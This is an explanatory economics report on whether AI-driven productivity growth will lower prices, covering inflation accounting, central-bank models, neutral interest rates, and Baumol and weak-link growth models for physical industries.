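# Will AI productivity growth lower prices, and how would the gains reach physical industries?

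## Productivity, prices and what "deflationary" means

Artificial intelligence (AI) may lower prices by raising labour productivity, or output per hour worked, which reduces the cost of work. If an accountant with AI software can close two sets of books in the time that one used to take, each set needs half as much labour, and competition between accountants should bring the fee down. Economists, central bankers and technology investors disagree about how large this effect will be. Some of the disagreement is about words, because "deflationary" can refer to lower accounting fees, to slower inflation, or to a fall in prices across the whole economy.

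The most influential version of the claim comes from Kevin Warsh, a former governor of the Federal Reserve (the Fed, the US central bank) who became its chair in May 2026. In *The Federal Reserve's Broken Leadership*, a Wall Street Journal opinion piece published six months earlier, Warsh (2025) predicted that AI would be "a significant disinflationary force" and would raise what workers can buy with their pay. Employ America, a research group that follows the Fed, describes the piece as a call for lower interest rates. Quartz reported that Kevin Hassett, President Trump's economic adviser, also argued that the Fed can cut interest rates because AI makes workers more productive, which lets the economy grow without inflation. As chair, Warsh has focused more on AI's risks, according to Rugaber (2026) in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*.

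Some investors make much stronger predictions. Vinod Khosla, an early backer of OpenAI, predicts in *Famed investor Vinod Khosla predicts free AI labor* (Shontell, 2026) that AI will be able to do 80% of jobs from about 2030. He said the $15 trillion of US output that consists of labour will then "mostly go away", leaving "a hugely deflationary economy". He suspects that by 2040 an income of $30,000, or even $10,000, will buy much more than $100,000 buys today. Fortune (2026) reported that Elon Musk thinks money will stop mattering by 2036.

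Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, described the mechanism in an interview with the podcaster Lenny Rachitsky, *Marc Andreessen: The real AI boom hasn't even started yet* (2026). Firms produce more output with less input, and the resulting glut makes prices collapse, so something that costs $100 today falls to $10 and then $1. He said this would be equivalent to "a giant raise" for the buyer. He was describing what would happen in a very fast transformation, but he expects a slower one.

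### Three readings of the claim

The most modest reading of "deflationary" concerns relative prices. A relative price is the price of one good compared with the prices of others, and it can fall while prices in general rise. Andreessen has himself argued for this version. Fortune (2023) reported that he pictures a future in which a wall-sized television costs $100 and a college degree costs $1 million. He divides the economy into a fast sector, where software lowers prices, and a slow sector, including health care, education and construction, where prices keep rising. An essay from his firm, a16z, attributes part of that rise to the Baumol effect, in which activities that improve slowly become relatively more expensive as others become more productive.

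When Warsh says "disinflationary", he is making a claim about the general price level, which is the average of all prices weighted by what people spend on each. Inflation is a rise in that average, and disinflation is a slowing of that rise. If inflation falls from 3% to 2%, prices are still rising on average.

Deflation is a fall in the general price level, and Khosla's figures require a very large one. For $10,000 in 2040 to match $100,000 in 2026, prices would have to fall by about 15% a year for fourteen years. Even his milder figure of $30,000 implies a fall of about 8% a year. Andreessen also wrote that if AI crashed wages, prices would "crash to near zero", in a post quoted in Landymore's *Top AI Investor Says Goal Is to Crash Human Wages*.

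People can easily mistake evidence for one of these readings as support for another. Warsh (2026) broke the Fed's preferred price index into its 199 components in *In Our Time*, his August 2026 speech at Jackson Hole and his first there as Fed chair. Over the previous year, 54% of the components had risen by more than 3%, against 32% in the two decades before the pandemic. The other 46% had risen by 3% or less, or had fallen, even though the index as a whole was up 3.7%. A fall in software prices therefore doesn't show that prices overall are falling.

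Prices can fall because costs fall, which is what Andreessen has in mind, or because demand falls. Deflation has more often come from falling demand, when customers spend less and firms cut prices to make sales, which is why Business Insider, reporting an earlier forecast of Khosla's, associated it with lower profits and stagnant growth. Citrini Research, a financial newsletter, published a scenario of that kind for AI in February 2026. As Lichtenberg (2026) summarises it in *OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla believes AI will be able to do 80%*, laid-off office workers cut their spending, machines make no discretionary purchases, and a "deflationary spiral" follows. Prices fall in both scenarios, but households become richer in Andreessen's and poorer in Citrini's, so falling prices alone don't show whether people are better off.

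### Wages, productivity and margins

A simple piece of accounting connects productivity to prices:

price growth ≈ wage growth − productivity growth + change in profit margins

Wages here include everything an employer pays for an hour of work. Wage growth minus productivity growth gives the growth of unit labour cost, the wages paid per unit of output. The last term is broader than its name suggests, because it covers every part of the price that does not go to labour, including the cost of machines, imports and taxes. For example, if labour's share of each dollar of sales falls from 60 cents to 59 cents and unit labour cost does not change, the price rises by 1.7%.

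If wages grow 4% a year and productivity grows 2%, unit labour costs grow 2%, and with steady margins so do prices. The 2% productivity figure is close to the recent US rate, which in March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics put at 2.2% a year over the current business cycle. If AI raises productivity growth to 3.5%, there are three pure cases for where the extra 1.5 points go, shown in the table.

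| Case (all figures % a year) | Wages | Productivity | Unit labour cost | Margins | Prices | Real wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Wage growth stays the same | 4 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Central bank holds inflation at 2% | 5.5 | 3.5 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Firms keep the gain | 4 | 3.5 | 0.5 | +1.5 | 2 | 2 |

If wages keep growing at 4%, inflation drops to 0.5%. That is a large disinflation, but not deflation. With steady margins, the general price level falls only when productivity grows faster than wages, which here would take more than 4% a year. If the central bank instead holds inflation at 2%, wages grow 5.5%. In both cases, what workers can buy with their pay grows 3.5% a year, which doubles it in 20 years. At 2% growth, doubling would take 35 years.

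Warsh seems to expect much of the gain to come as higher wages. "Productivity gains are the predecessor to wage gains", he said in a December 2025 interview quoted by GlobeSt, a property news site. That is consistent with rising living standards, but any part of the gain that goes into faster growth of money wages can't also slow price growth.

When firms keep the gain, it changes neither prices nor wages. Pass-through, the share of a cost change that reaches the buyer's price, is zero in the table's last case. Warsh treats that outcome as possible. He said at Jackson Hole that profits at large US companies had grown more than 20% in a year and that margins were high by historical standards. He also said it was unknown how much of AI's surplus will stay with AI labs, chipmakers, energy producers and cloud providers, and how much will eventually reach other businesses and consumers.

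Margins also have to pay for equipment, so total factor productivity (TFP), or output per unit of labour and capital combined, matters as well as labour productivity. If a firm doubles its output per hour by renting more computing power, its labour productivity doubles but its TFP rises by less. Its ability to cut prices also rises by less, because it must pay for the computing out of the same revenue. Because AI is capital-intensive, labour productivity figures alone will probably overstate the fall in total costs.

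*Kevin Warsh Is Right About Fed Reform* (Kedia, 2026) cites estimates of AI's effect on annual productivity growth ranging from about 0.07 percentage points, the economist Daron Acemoglu's ceiling for total factor productivity (TFP), to Goldman Sachs's 1.5 points. The worked example uses Goldman's figure. An increase as small as Acemoglu's would barely show up in inflation statistics. Kedia criticizes Warsh for offering "a forecast dressed as a framework", because how the Fed should respond to higher productivity is a separate question from whether productivity will rise.

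A one-off productivity improvement slows inflation only while it is happening. Hetzel (2026), in *Reforming the Federal Reserve*, quotes a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI will raise the level of labour productivity by 15%. Spread over ten years, that would add about 1.4 percentage points a year to productivity growth. After that it would add nothing, and unless another improvement took over, inflation would return to the rate that wages and margins would otherwise have produced.

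The same accounting applies to the wage-crash scenario: if wages and prices both fall by 90%, a worker can buy exactly what they could before. The gain in Andreessen's post therefore has to come from productivity growth, and households benefit only if they still have an income to spend. Khosla accepts this and, according to Lichtenberg, proposes a national wealth fund, taxes on robots and AI, and a universal basic income to get money to people whose labour no longer earns any.

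### Why a central bank can keep prices rising

A central bank has considerable control over growth in total spending. When it lowers its interest rate, borrowing gets cheaper, households and firms spend more, and firms with more customers bid up wages and raise prices. Growth in total spending is roughly inflation plus growth in real output. In the example, if hours worked stay constant, output and prices each rise 2% a year before AI, so spending grows 4%. If productivity growth rises to 3.5%, inflation falls to 0.5% if spending still grows 4%, but stays at 2% if the central bank lets spending grow 5.5%.

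Most central banks in rich countries have an inflation target, and a falling price level misses it just as high inflation does. Warsh called the Fed's 2% "a firm, fixed target" at Jackson Hole. Jefferson (2026), the Fed's vice chair, argues in *Economic Outlook and Supply-Side (Dis)Inflation Dynamics* that monetary policy, by keeping demand in line with supply, can influence whether productivity gains end up pushing inflation up or down. Warsh made a similar point in his op-ed, where he wrote that "inflation is a choice" and blamed high inflation on the Fed. That is in tension with his forecast, because if the Fed chooses the inflation rate, AI can lower it only until the Fed reacts.

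A central bank's response need not be a rate cut. Jefferson and Roubini (2026) both point out that faster productivity growth tends to raise the neutral interest rate, the inflation-adjusted rate that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy.

A central bank could also choose not to offset the fall. Kedia thinks there is a respectable case for letting lower production costs reduce prices, though he presents this as a long-run change to the 2% target, not a reason to cut rates soon. The average worker's real gain is the same under either policy, but the choice matters to debtors and savers. A family with a fixed mortgage payment does better when wages grow 5.5% and inflation is 2%, because the payment shrinks faster relative to its pay. The owner of a fixed-rate bond does better with 0.5% inflation.

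The offset would presumably fail if prices fell fast enough. If they fell 15% a year, as Khosla's more extreme figure requires, cash would gain about 18% a year in buying power, and a zero interest rate would do little to persuade people to spend it. The central bank or the government would need other ways to get money to people. Productivity forecasts in the ordinary range don't imply price falls anywhere near that fast.

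### Cheap services under a 2% target

Individual prices can diverge even when average inflation is held steady. Suppose households spend 20% of their budget on services such as tax advice, software and tutoring, and AI makes these services 10% cheaper every year. That lowers overall inflation by 2 points (20% of 10%). For overall inflation to be 2%, prices in the other 80% of the budget must rise by an average of 5% a year, which adds 4 points (80% of 5%).

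If those other prices had risen only 2%, the general price level would have fallen by 0.4%. They rise faster than that because the central bank keeps total spending growing. Households spend the money they save on tax advice on restaurants, builders and rent, and those businesses have to match pay that is rising elsewhere. AI-made services get about 14% cheaper each year relative to everything else, but inflation is still 2%, as it might have been without AI.

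A household's inflation rate can also differ from the average. A family that spends only 5% of its budget on the services that are getting cheaper faces inflation of 4.25%, and might understandably think that AI has made life more expensive.

The downward pull on inflation also weakens over time. If people keep buying the same quantities, the services that are getting cheaper take up a smaller share of the budget each year. After five years their share has fallen from 20% to about 11%, and other prices need to rise only 3.4% a year to keep inflation at 2%. The pull stays as strong only if people buy much more of these services as their prices fall.

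### Cognitive work and physical industries

The services in that example consist of cognitive work, meaning work with information that a person could in principle do entirely on a computer. AI is strongest at this kind of work. *Deutsche Bank asked AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites research by the AI company Anthropic, which found that AI tools could in theory automate 94% of computer and mathematical work and 90% of office and administrative work. Those figures measure exposure, meaning how much of the work AI could do. Firms' actual use of AI was only a fraction of that.

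Physical industries are those whose output requires moving or changing matter: construction, manufacturing, farming, mining, energy, transport and hands-on care. They supply houses, food and heating, which limits how much a household can gain from cheap cognitive work alone. If the services in the example became completely free, the household would save 20% of its budget, equivalent to a one-time 25% rise in income. To reach Khosla's tenfold gain, the price of everything else would also have to fall by 87.5%.

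Khosla thinks robots will make everything else cheap. According to Lichtenberg, he expects households to pay a few hundred dollars a month for a robot, much as they now lease a car, and robots to take over farm labour and assembly lines. He also predicts nearly free health care, except for procedures such as heart surgery. Andreessen is more doubtful about physical industries. He told Rachitsky that he has come to agree with the investor Peter Thiel that the past fifty years brought plenty of progress in digital technology but very little in the physical world. Andreessen blames regulation, unions and cartels, and expects them to slow AI down as well.

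Robots are one way that cheaper cognitive work could lower the prices of physical goods. Physical production also uses cognitive work directly, since someone has to design the bridge, schedule the crews and file for the permit. AI may also be a general-purpose technology, as Warsh called it at Jackson Hole, meaning one that is used across most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions, as steam power, electricity and computing did. Such a technology would eventually reach farms and building sites, partly through inventions that nobody has made yet. So far, Quartz reports, professional and financial services are adopting AI faster than manufacturing, retail and construction.

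Two questions therefore need evidence. The first is how much of the saving reaches buyers when AI makes work more productive, and whether the general price level falls or higher wages, wider profit margins and central bank policy keep it from falling. The second is how far the gains extend beyond computer-based work into construction, manufacturing, transport and farming.

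## What macroeconomic models predict for inflation and interest rates

The worked example in the previous section took wage growth as given. Macroeconomic models are designed to explain it, along with prices and interest rates, and in most of them wages change when productivity rises. Most of the models that central banks use for this kind of question are based on the New Keynesian model, which has three parts. Households decide how much to spend based on their expected future income and the interest rate after inflation. Firms charge a margin over their costs, but their prices are "sticky", meaning only some firms can change them in any one quarter. The central bank follows a rule, raising its interest rate when inflation or output is high and cutting it when they are low.

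The sticky prices produce an equation for inflation:

inflation this quarter = β × expected inflation next quarter + κ × real marginal cost

Real marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit relative to its price, measured as a percentage deviation from normal. β is just below one. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Inflation* (Abo-Zaid, 2026) sets κ at 0.085, so a 1% fall in costs directly lowers that quarter's inflation by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The effect is larger if firms expect the lower costs to last. Economists usually solve these models approximately, around a normal growth path. That works for changes of a percentage point or two, but not for price falls as large as Khosla's forecast requires.

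### A gain that nobody expected

Suppose productivity unexpectedly rises by 1% and the gain then slowly fades. Each unit of output takes less labour, so costs fall. Firms that can change their prices lower them, or raise them less than they had planned, while the rest keep their old prices. Because prices lag behind costs, spending and output rise by less than potential output, the amount the economy could produce without pushing up inflation. Firms can fill their orders with fewer hours of work, which holds wages down and lowers inflation a little further. The central bank then cuts its rate, spending picks up, and inflation returns to target.

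*From Servers to Rates* (Melina and Villa, 2025), an International Monetary Fund working paper, simulates a typical gain in total factor productivity (TFP) using a model fitted to US data from 1980 to 2024. In the model, output rises by about half a percent, inflation dips by a few hundredths of a percentage point a quarter, and the policy rate falls slightly.

Even that small dip occurs only if the central bank reacts too little. In the textbook model, a central bank that immediately adjusted its rate by the right amount would keep inflation on target, and the productivity gain would go entirely into output and real wages. The standard theory therefore contains the tension between Warsh's forecast and the Fed's control over inflation.

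The dip also depends on the gain being temporary. In a May 2026 speech, *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality*, Alberto Musalem, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, said that higher productivity lowers costs but also leads people to expect higher incomes. If they expect productivity to keep growing quickly for years, households spend more now and firms invest more. The extra demand for labour pushes up wages, possibly by enough to outweigh the original cost saving, so the same 1% gain can raise inflation.

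### A gain that people see coming

AI's largest productivity gains, if they come, are still ahead, but people already expect them. The St. Louis Fed's *Can AI Optimism Raise Inflation?* (Miguel Faria-e-Castro and Serdar Ozkan, 2026) studies this situation using the bank's New Keynesian model. In the simulation, households and firms learn that productivity will be substantially higher in four quarters. Productivity does not change before then.

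Output and inflation both rise straight away. Households expect higher incomes and start spending more before the productivity gain arrives, while firms modestly increase investment to prepare for the new technology. Potential output hasn't risen yet, so the extra demand pushes up prices, and the Fed raises its rate. Firms that expect lower inflation next year have less reason to raise prices today, but in this model the extra spending has a larger effect on inflation. When the productivity gain arrives in the fourth quarter, potential output catches up, inflation falls back towards 2%, and the Fed can cut its rate.

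Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan also model a Fed that accommodates the news by holding its policy rate constant. The initial jumps in output and inflation are then substantially larger, and inflation stays above target even when the productivity gain arrives. The gain raises the neutral interest rate, so an unchanged policy rate becomes more stimulative.

In a third run, the expected productivity gain never comes. Everyone behaves as before for three quarters because nobody knows that the news is false. Then output and investment growth drop sharply, but inflation remains high because potential output never grew to meet the built-up demand. The Fed keeps its rate above normal while growth stagnates.

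In *The impact of artificial intelligence on output and inflation* (2024), Aldasoro, Doerr and other economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, reached a similar result using a different method. Their model covers many industries and treats AI as a permanent rise in productivity, larger in industries more exposed to it. If households and firms don't anticipate the later gains, supply grows faster than spending and AI lowers inflation at first. Moderate inflation follows as incomes rise and demand catches up. If people do anticipate the gains, inflation rises immediately.

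Musalem's distinction between temporary and lasting gains fits with this. In all of these models, whether inflation rises or falls at first depends largely on how much richer people expect to become compared with how much more the economy can already produce.

Aldasoro, Doerr and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, labour markets and inflation*, judged that AI was more likely to fit the unanticipated case, as earlier general-purpose technologies had. They wrote that in July 2024, before most of the investment boom in data centres, chips and power supply for AI. By May 2026, Musalem thought that firms and investors clearly expected large gains, and that the rising share prices of AI companies were already helping to drive consumer spending. That looks much more like the anticipated case, at least for people who own shares. Workers who expect to lose their jobs to AI presumably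 don't spend as if they were about to get a pay rise.

In the BIS model, an industry's own exposure to AI has little correlation with how much its output grows in the long run, because total demand and the prices of its inputs matter more. A builder who barely uses AI can still gain if customers are richer and architects charge less. For the same overall productivity gain, output grows twice as much when AI raises productivity in industries that make consumption goods as when it does so in industries that make investment goods.

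### The build-out as extra demand

Melina and Villa focus on the investment itself, using a model that separates information and communication technology (ICT), such as servers and software, from other capital. The shock they study makes it easier to turn ICT spending into productive equipment. Firms respond by investing more, which raises demand for labour and goods before much of the new capacity is in use. After a typical shock, output rises by about 0.6% over five years. Annualised inflation rises by about 0.1 percentage points in the first year, then eases as the equipment adds to supply.

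How much wages rise depends on the elasticity of substitution between ICT and labour, which measures how easily one can replace the other. The two are complements if the elasticity is below one, so a shortage of either limits output, while a value above one means computers can fairly readily replace workers. Melina and Villa estimate a historical value of 1.51, but since AI may change it, they also try 0.5 and 3. They combine each value with two paths for US ICT investment, which had already passed 4% of GDP in 2024. The conservative path reaches 4.3% by 2029 and the ambitious one 5.0%, which is above the dot-com peak.

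| ICT investment by 2029 | Elasticity of substitution | GDP growth | Inflation | Neutral rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3% of GDP | 0.5 (complements) | +0.44 | +0.44 | +0.37 |
| 4.3% of GDP | 1.51 (historical) | +0.13 | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| 4.3% of GDP | 3 (substitutes) | +0.11 | +0.09 | −0.02 |
| 5.0% of GDP | 0.5 (complements) | +0.86 | +0.85 | +0.73 |
| 5.0% of GDP | 1.51 (historical) | +0.25 | +0.23 | +0.02 |
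| 5.0% of GDP | 3 (substitutes) | +0.22 | +0.17 | −0.03 |

*Average annual effect over five years, in percentage points, from Melina and Villa.*

Inflation rises in every row, and by far the most when AI needs workers alongside it. That ranking arises partly because Melina and Villa hold the investment path fixed. When ICT and labour are complements, firms invest that much only if the technological improvement is much larger. When they apply the same improvement to all three versions, the order reverses. Inflation peaks at about 0.04 points a quarter with an elasticity of 3, but at only slightly above 0.01 with an elasticity of 0.5, because firms that can replace workers with computers invest far more. The fixed-investment comparison is probably more useful to a central bank, which can observe investment but not the underlying improvement.

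These figures cover only the build-out. Melina and Villa left out any direct effect of AI on TFP, which would lower inflation in the same model. The table therefore shows how much AI would have to lower inflation to offset the effect of the build-out. Using the historical elasticity, that is between 0.1 and 0.25 percentage points a year, which AI could readily achieve if Goldman Sachs's productivity forecast is right, but not if Acemoglu's is.

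### Costs and margins that rise with AI

Abo-Zaid's model puts the upward and downward forces into one equation. In its simplest version, a single firm uses more AI, and its price changes by

(margin effect − productivity effect + λ × demand effect) ÷ (1 + λ × price sensitivity of demand)

where λ measures how steeply the firm's costs rise as it produces more. The denominator is always positive, so the numerator decides the sign. Suppose more AI cuts the firm's costs by 3%, while better pricing software lets it widen its margin by 1%. Its price falls unless AI-related demand adds at least 2% to its costs. If λ is 0.5, that would take a 4% increase in demand. If λ is zero, because the firm can expand without straining its capacity, extra demand has no effect on the price at all.

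The full model adds two more forces that raise inflation. First, AI needs scarce inputs such as computing power and electricity, whose prices rise as firms adopt it. Abo-Zaid sets these inputs at 10% of costs, so a 20% rise in their price would cancel a 2% productivity gain. Second, software for screening, monitoring and scheduling may give employers more power over workers by making it harder to leave for a better offer. In the model, this raises a firm's cost of expanding its workforce. Productivity is the only one of the five forces that lowers inflation.

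His solution shows which assumptions decide the outcome. Call the boost to demand D, and call N the productivity gain minus the three forces that raise costs and margins. With his calibration, AI raises inflation whenever

0.5 × D > (1.083 − ρ) × N

where ρ, between zero and one, is the share of an AI surge that persists from one quarter to the next. If N is negative, inflation rises whatever demand does. If N is positive, persistence matters a great deal. At ρ = 0.5, demand has to exceed N by 17% to push inflation up, but at ρ = 0.9 it needs to be only 37% of N. A lasting fall in costs brings lasting interest rate cuts, and these stimulate enough spending to offset most of the fall in prices.

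The condition doesn't include the central bank's response to inflation. A stronger response shrinks AI's effect on inflation, whether up or down, but can't reverse it. At ρ = 0.9, doubling the response more than halves the effect.

Abo-Zaid's model probably overstates, in one respect, how much productivity lowers inflation. In the textbook version, a productivity gain raises potential output, leaving actual output below it. In Abo-Zaid's version, the gain pushes output above the central bank's benchmark, so the bank treats some of the output that AI makes possible as overheating and restrains it.

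Abo-Zaid then estimates the forces from US data and finds that N is negative, meaning costs and margins have risen by more than productivity has lowered them. On his broadest index of AI activity, a typical surge raises inflation by 0.56 points, of which 0.38 comes through demand and 0.18 through costs and margins. AI patents, the measure least related to data centres, have no clear effect on inflation. His comparison of industries also suggests that AI activity raises inflation.

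The sign of N is an estimate from past data, though, and the theory allows either sign. The estimate relates inflation to AI activity over a period that includes the pandemic, and the series that includes data centres covers only 45 quarters. Abo-Zaid controls for the post-2020 surge in inflation, but anything else that raised prices while companies were building data centres could still distort the estimate. N could also change sign as the technology matures. Simone Lenzu of the New York Fed argues in Liberty Street Economics' *AI’s Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026) that the effect on inflation depends on whether AI raises productivity faster than it raises adoption costs. Early on, firms spend heavily on reorganisation and data systems, and measured productivity can fall before it rises.

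### Why lower inflation need not mean lower interest rates

The neutral, or natural, interest rate balances what households want to save against what firms want to invest. Jefferson argues that a persistent rise in productivity growth would probably push it up, at least temporarily, because consumers who expect higher incomes save less and firms want to invest more when each machine earns more. With less saving and more borrowing, a higher interest rate is needed to keep demand in line with supply.

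In the textbook model the neutral rate moves in proportion to expected growth in consumption. With Abo-Zaid's calibration, the multiple is 1.5. The effect on policy is easiest to see in a simple rule, in which the central bank sets its rate at

neutral rate + 2% inflation target + 1.5 × (inflation − 2%)

If the neutral rate is 1% and inflation is 3%, the rule gives an interest rate of 4.5%. Suppose AI then brings inflation down to 2%. If the neutral rate stays at 1%, the central bank would cut its interest rate to 3%. But if people also expect growth to be one percentage point faster, the neutral rate rises to 2.5%, and the rule gives 4.5% again.

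A one-point rise in growth is near the optimistic end of the forecasts. If AI added only Acemoglu's 0.07 points, the neutral rate would rise by about 0.1 points, but a gain that small would hardly lower inflation by a point either. Productivity growth is unlikely to lower inflation much without also raising the neutral rate somewhat, unless people expect the gain to fade.

The effect on the neutral rate also depends on the timing of the gain. Musalem explains that a productivity gain that fades lowers the neutral rate because people expect productivity to fall. A gain that arrives gradually and then stays, such as Goldman's 15% over a decade, raises the rate during the transition. According to Liberty Street Economics, only permanently faster growth, perhaps because AI speeds up research, would raise the rate permanently.

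In February 2026, the Fed's Jefferson thought that strong productivity growth might help bring inflation down to target. But in November he told a conference that the AI build-out was currently pushing up demand and inflation, and he gave no date for the productivity gains that might relieve it (Schneider 2026, *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'*). The Fed was expected to raise its rate by a quarter of a point in December, from a range of 3.75%–4%.

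### The case for cutting anyway

One argument for lower rates follows from the same rule. If inflation falls from 3% to 2% while the Fed leaves its rate at 4%, the rate after inflation rises from 1% to 2%, which tightens policy. Unless the neutral rate has risen just as much, the Fed would be holding back output that the economy could produce without raising inflation. This is a good reason to cut rates once inflation has fallen, but not to cut them in advance.

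A bolder argument is that low rates help cause the productivity gains. Data centres, research and retraining cost money up front, so cheaper borrowing could speed up adoption and lower inflation later. Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan acknowledge that they can't test this with their model, because productivity growth in it doesn't depend on economic conditions. They note that in reality, tighter policy could slow AI deployment.

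Musalem takes the argument seriously but thinks it requires a lot of faith that the technology will deliver and that the Fed's rate has much influence over investment in it. The argument also assumes that the public will keep believing in the 2% target while inflation stays above it. If investors stopped believing in the target, they would demand higher long-term interest rates as compensation, and a cut meant to encourage investment could discourage it. He would rather restrain demand now and cut later if the gains appear. The Fed's decision not to raise rates during the productivity boom of the 1990s is often cited as a precedent for patience, but he points out that the Fed didn't cut rates to accommodate the boom either.

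Under Musalem's approach, the Fed might recognise the gains late and keep rates too high for a year or two. The models suggest that keeping rates too low is worse when inflation is already above target. In the St. Louis Fed's experiment, holding the rate down leaves inflation persistently high even though productivity grows as the optimists expected.

### If AI displaces workers

The argument for a higher neutral rate assumes that people who expect to gain from AI will spend more, but job displacement weakens that argument. Aldasoro and colleagues stress the mismatch between the skills that AI makes obsolete and those that new jobs require. A greater mismatch keeps displaced workers out of work for longer, perhaps permanently for some, and reduces their consumption, which strengthens the disinflation.

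Higher incomes elsewhere may not make up for this. Suppose AI moves $100 billion a year from workers who spend 95% of their income to shareholders who spend 60% of theirs. Total income stays the same, but consumption falls by $35 billion and saving rises by the same amount. Unless firms want to invest that much more, the neutral rate has to fall. Musalem accepts that a shrinking labour share and rising inequality could lower the neutral rate in this way, which would justify lower policy rates. This effect is similar to, but milder than, Citrini's deflationary spiral.

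Melina and Villa's results seem to suggest that the effect is tiny. Even when AI replaces labour easily, their neutral rate falls by only 0.02 or 0.03 percentage points, and inflation still rises. But in their model every household owns a share of the capital, so households recover part of their lost wages as capital income. The model leaves out workers without savings who cut their spending when they lose their jobs. If displacement were widespread and ownership stayed as concentrated as it is now, the neutral rate would probably fall further than their figures suggest, and inflation would rise less or even fall.

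## What growth models predict when thinking gets cheap and physical work does not

The models in the previous section assume a given productivity gain from AI and trace its effect on inflation over a few years. Economists use growth models, which cover decades, to try to explain how large that gain will be. These models usually leave out money and central banks, so they can predict relative prices and real wages but not inflation. In the growth models relevant here, some work gets cheap while other work stays expensive, and the models differ mainly in how much the expensive work limits the gains from the cheap work.

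### The Baumol effect

Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, divided the economy into a progressive sector, where output per hour rises quickly, and a non-progressive sector, where it rises slowly or not at all. Employers in both sectors compete for the same workers, so wages rise in both.

Suppose an accountant and a plasterer each earn $200 a day. The accountant closes one set of books a day and the plasterer finishes one room, so each job costs $200. AI then lets the accountant close two sets a day. If pay rises to $300 in both trades, a set of books costs $150 and a room costs $300. If pay stays at $200, they cost $100 and $200. Either way, a room costs twice as much as a set of books, because the relative price depends on productivity, not on how much pay rises in both trades.

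The blog Monetary Equivalence (2017) quotes Baumol's conclusion that relative costs in the slow sector rise "cumulatively and without limit". But the plasterer's daily pay still buys the plastering of one room, and it now buys two sets of books instead of one. People lose if their incomes don't keep up with wages, a problem that *Revisiting Baumol's Disease* raises about poorer households and personal services.

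Price data fit the theory well. In *Baumol's Diseases*, Nordhaus studied industries from 1948 to 2001 and found that technologically stagnant ones clearly had rising relative prices and falling relative output. Average productivity growth also falls as workers move into services where productivity rises slowly. In *Structural Change within the Services Sector and the Future of Cost Disease*, Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi (2022) found that this shift played an important part in the post-war US productivity slowdown.

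### Weak links and the shrinking share of cheap inputs

If the elasticity of substitution between cognitive and physical work is σ, a 1% fall in the relative price of cognitive work leads firms to use about σ% more of it relative to physical work. When σ is below one, the two are complements, and total spending on cognitive work falls as it gets cheaper because firms don't buy enough extra to make up for the lower price. If architectural drawings were free, a builder might order a few more per house, but not a hundred times more.

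Suppose cognitive work accounts for 40% of costs and its relative price halves. If σ is 0.5, firms use 41% more of it relative to other inputs, and its share of costs falls to 32%. If the price instead fell by 99%, the share would fall to about 6%. If σ were 1, the share would stay at 40%, and if σ were 2, halving the price would raise the share to 57%.

Economists call an essential task a weak link when its slow improvement limits total output. For example, a construction firm with unlimited drawings, permits and schedules can't build faster than its crews can pour concrete. The idea goes back to Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" model, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

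Aghion, Jones and Jones used this approach in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* to study AI as a form of automation. In their model, machines gradually take over more tasks, and those left to people can hold back growth. Growth can still explode if AI fully automates both production and research. Slides from the Hoover Institution (2025) describe a version in which labour keeps earning two thirds of GDP even as its share of tasks falls towards zero, because the remaining tasks are scarce and essential. That result holds only as automation approaches 100%, so it may have little bearing on today's economy.

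As machines improve, each task they already do takes a smaller share of costs, but machines also take over new tasks, which raises their share. In the model of *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), the second effect is larger when tasks are complements, and capital's share of income grows. Spending on AI can therefore rise even in an economy with weak links.

### The gain if part of the economy became free

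A limiting case shows how much the weak links could matter. Suppose tasks that account for a share s of costs become free and unlimited, while the inputs to all other tasks stay fixed. If σ is below one, output is multiplied by

(1 − s)^(σ/(σ − 1))

The formula comes from a production function with a constant σ. Output raised to the power (σ − 1)/σ equals the sum of two terms, one for the cheap tasks and one for the rest, and each term makes up the same share of the sum as its tasks do of costs. When σ is below one, the power is negative, so the cheap tasks' term shrinks toward zero as their quantity grows without limit. This leaves a fraction 1 − s of the original sum, where s is the cheap tasks' initial share of costs. Raising that fraction to the power σ/(σ − 1) gives output as a multiple of its original level.

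| Share of costs that becomes free | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.007 | 1.02 | 1.08 |
| 20% | 1.08 | 1.25 | 2.4 |
| 40% | 1.19 | 1.67 | 7.7 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 10 | 10,000 |

*Factor by which output rises.*

The 2% row is Stanford economist Charles Jones's software example. Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP, so unlimited free software would make the economy only about 2% larger if σ is 0.5. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports a more extreme calculation by Jones, in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19%, implying a σ of 0.2.

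If σ is 0.5 and cognitive work makes up 40% of costs, a tenfold increase in cognitive work raises output by 56%. Further improvements in AI would add little, because the most output can rise is 67%. If σ is 0.8, the same tenfold increase slightly more than doubles output, and further improvements could eventually raise it to nearly eight times its original level. People who disagree about σ will therefore disagree about whether continued AI progress matters much for the economy.

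Very cheap thinking could make builders, land and machinery much more expensive. In the limiting case with σ = 0.5, these scarce inputs go from earning 60% of output to earning all of it, and output is 67% larger, so each unit of them earns about 2.8 times as much in real terms. If the central bank kept the general price level constant, their price in dollars would nearly triple. At σ = 0.25, where output rises only 19%, it would nearly double.

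That calculation assumes that nobody moves from an office to a building site, that nobody builds more machines, and that AI has no effect on research. Dropping any of these assumptions would raise output, and dropping either of the first two would also hold down the price of the scarce inputs.

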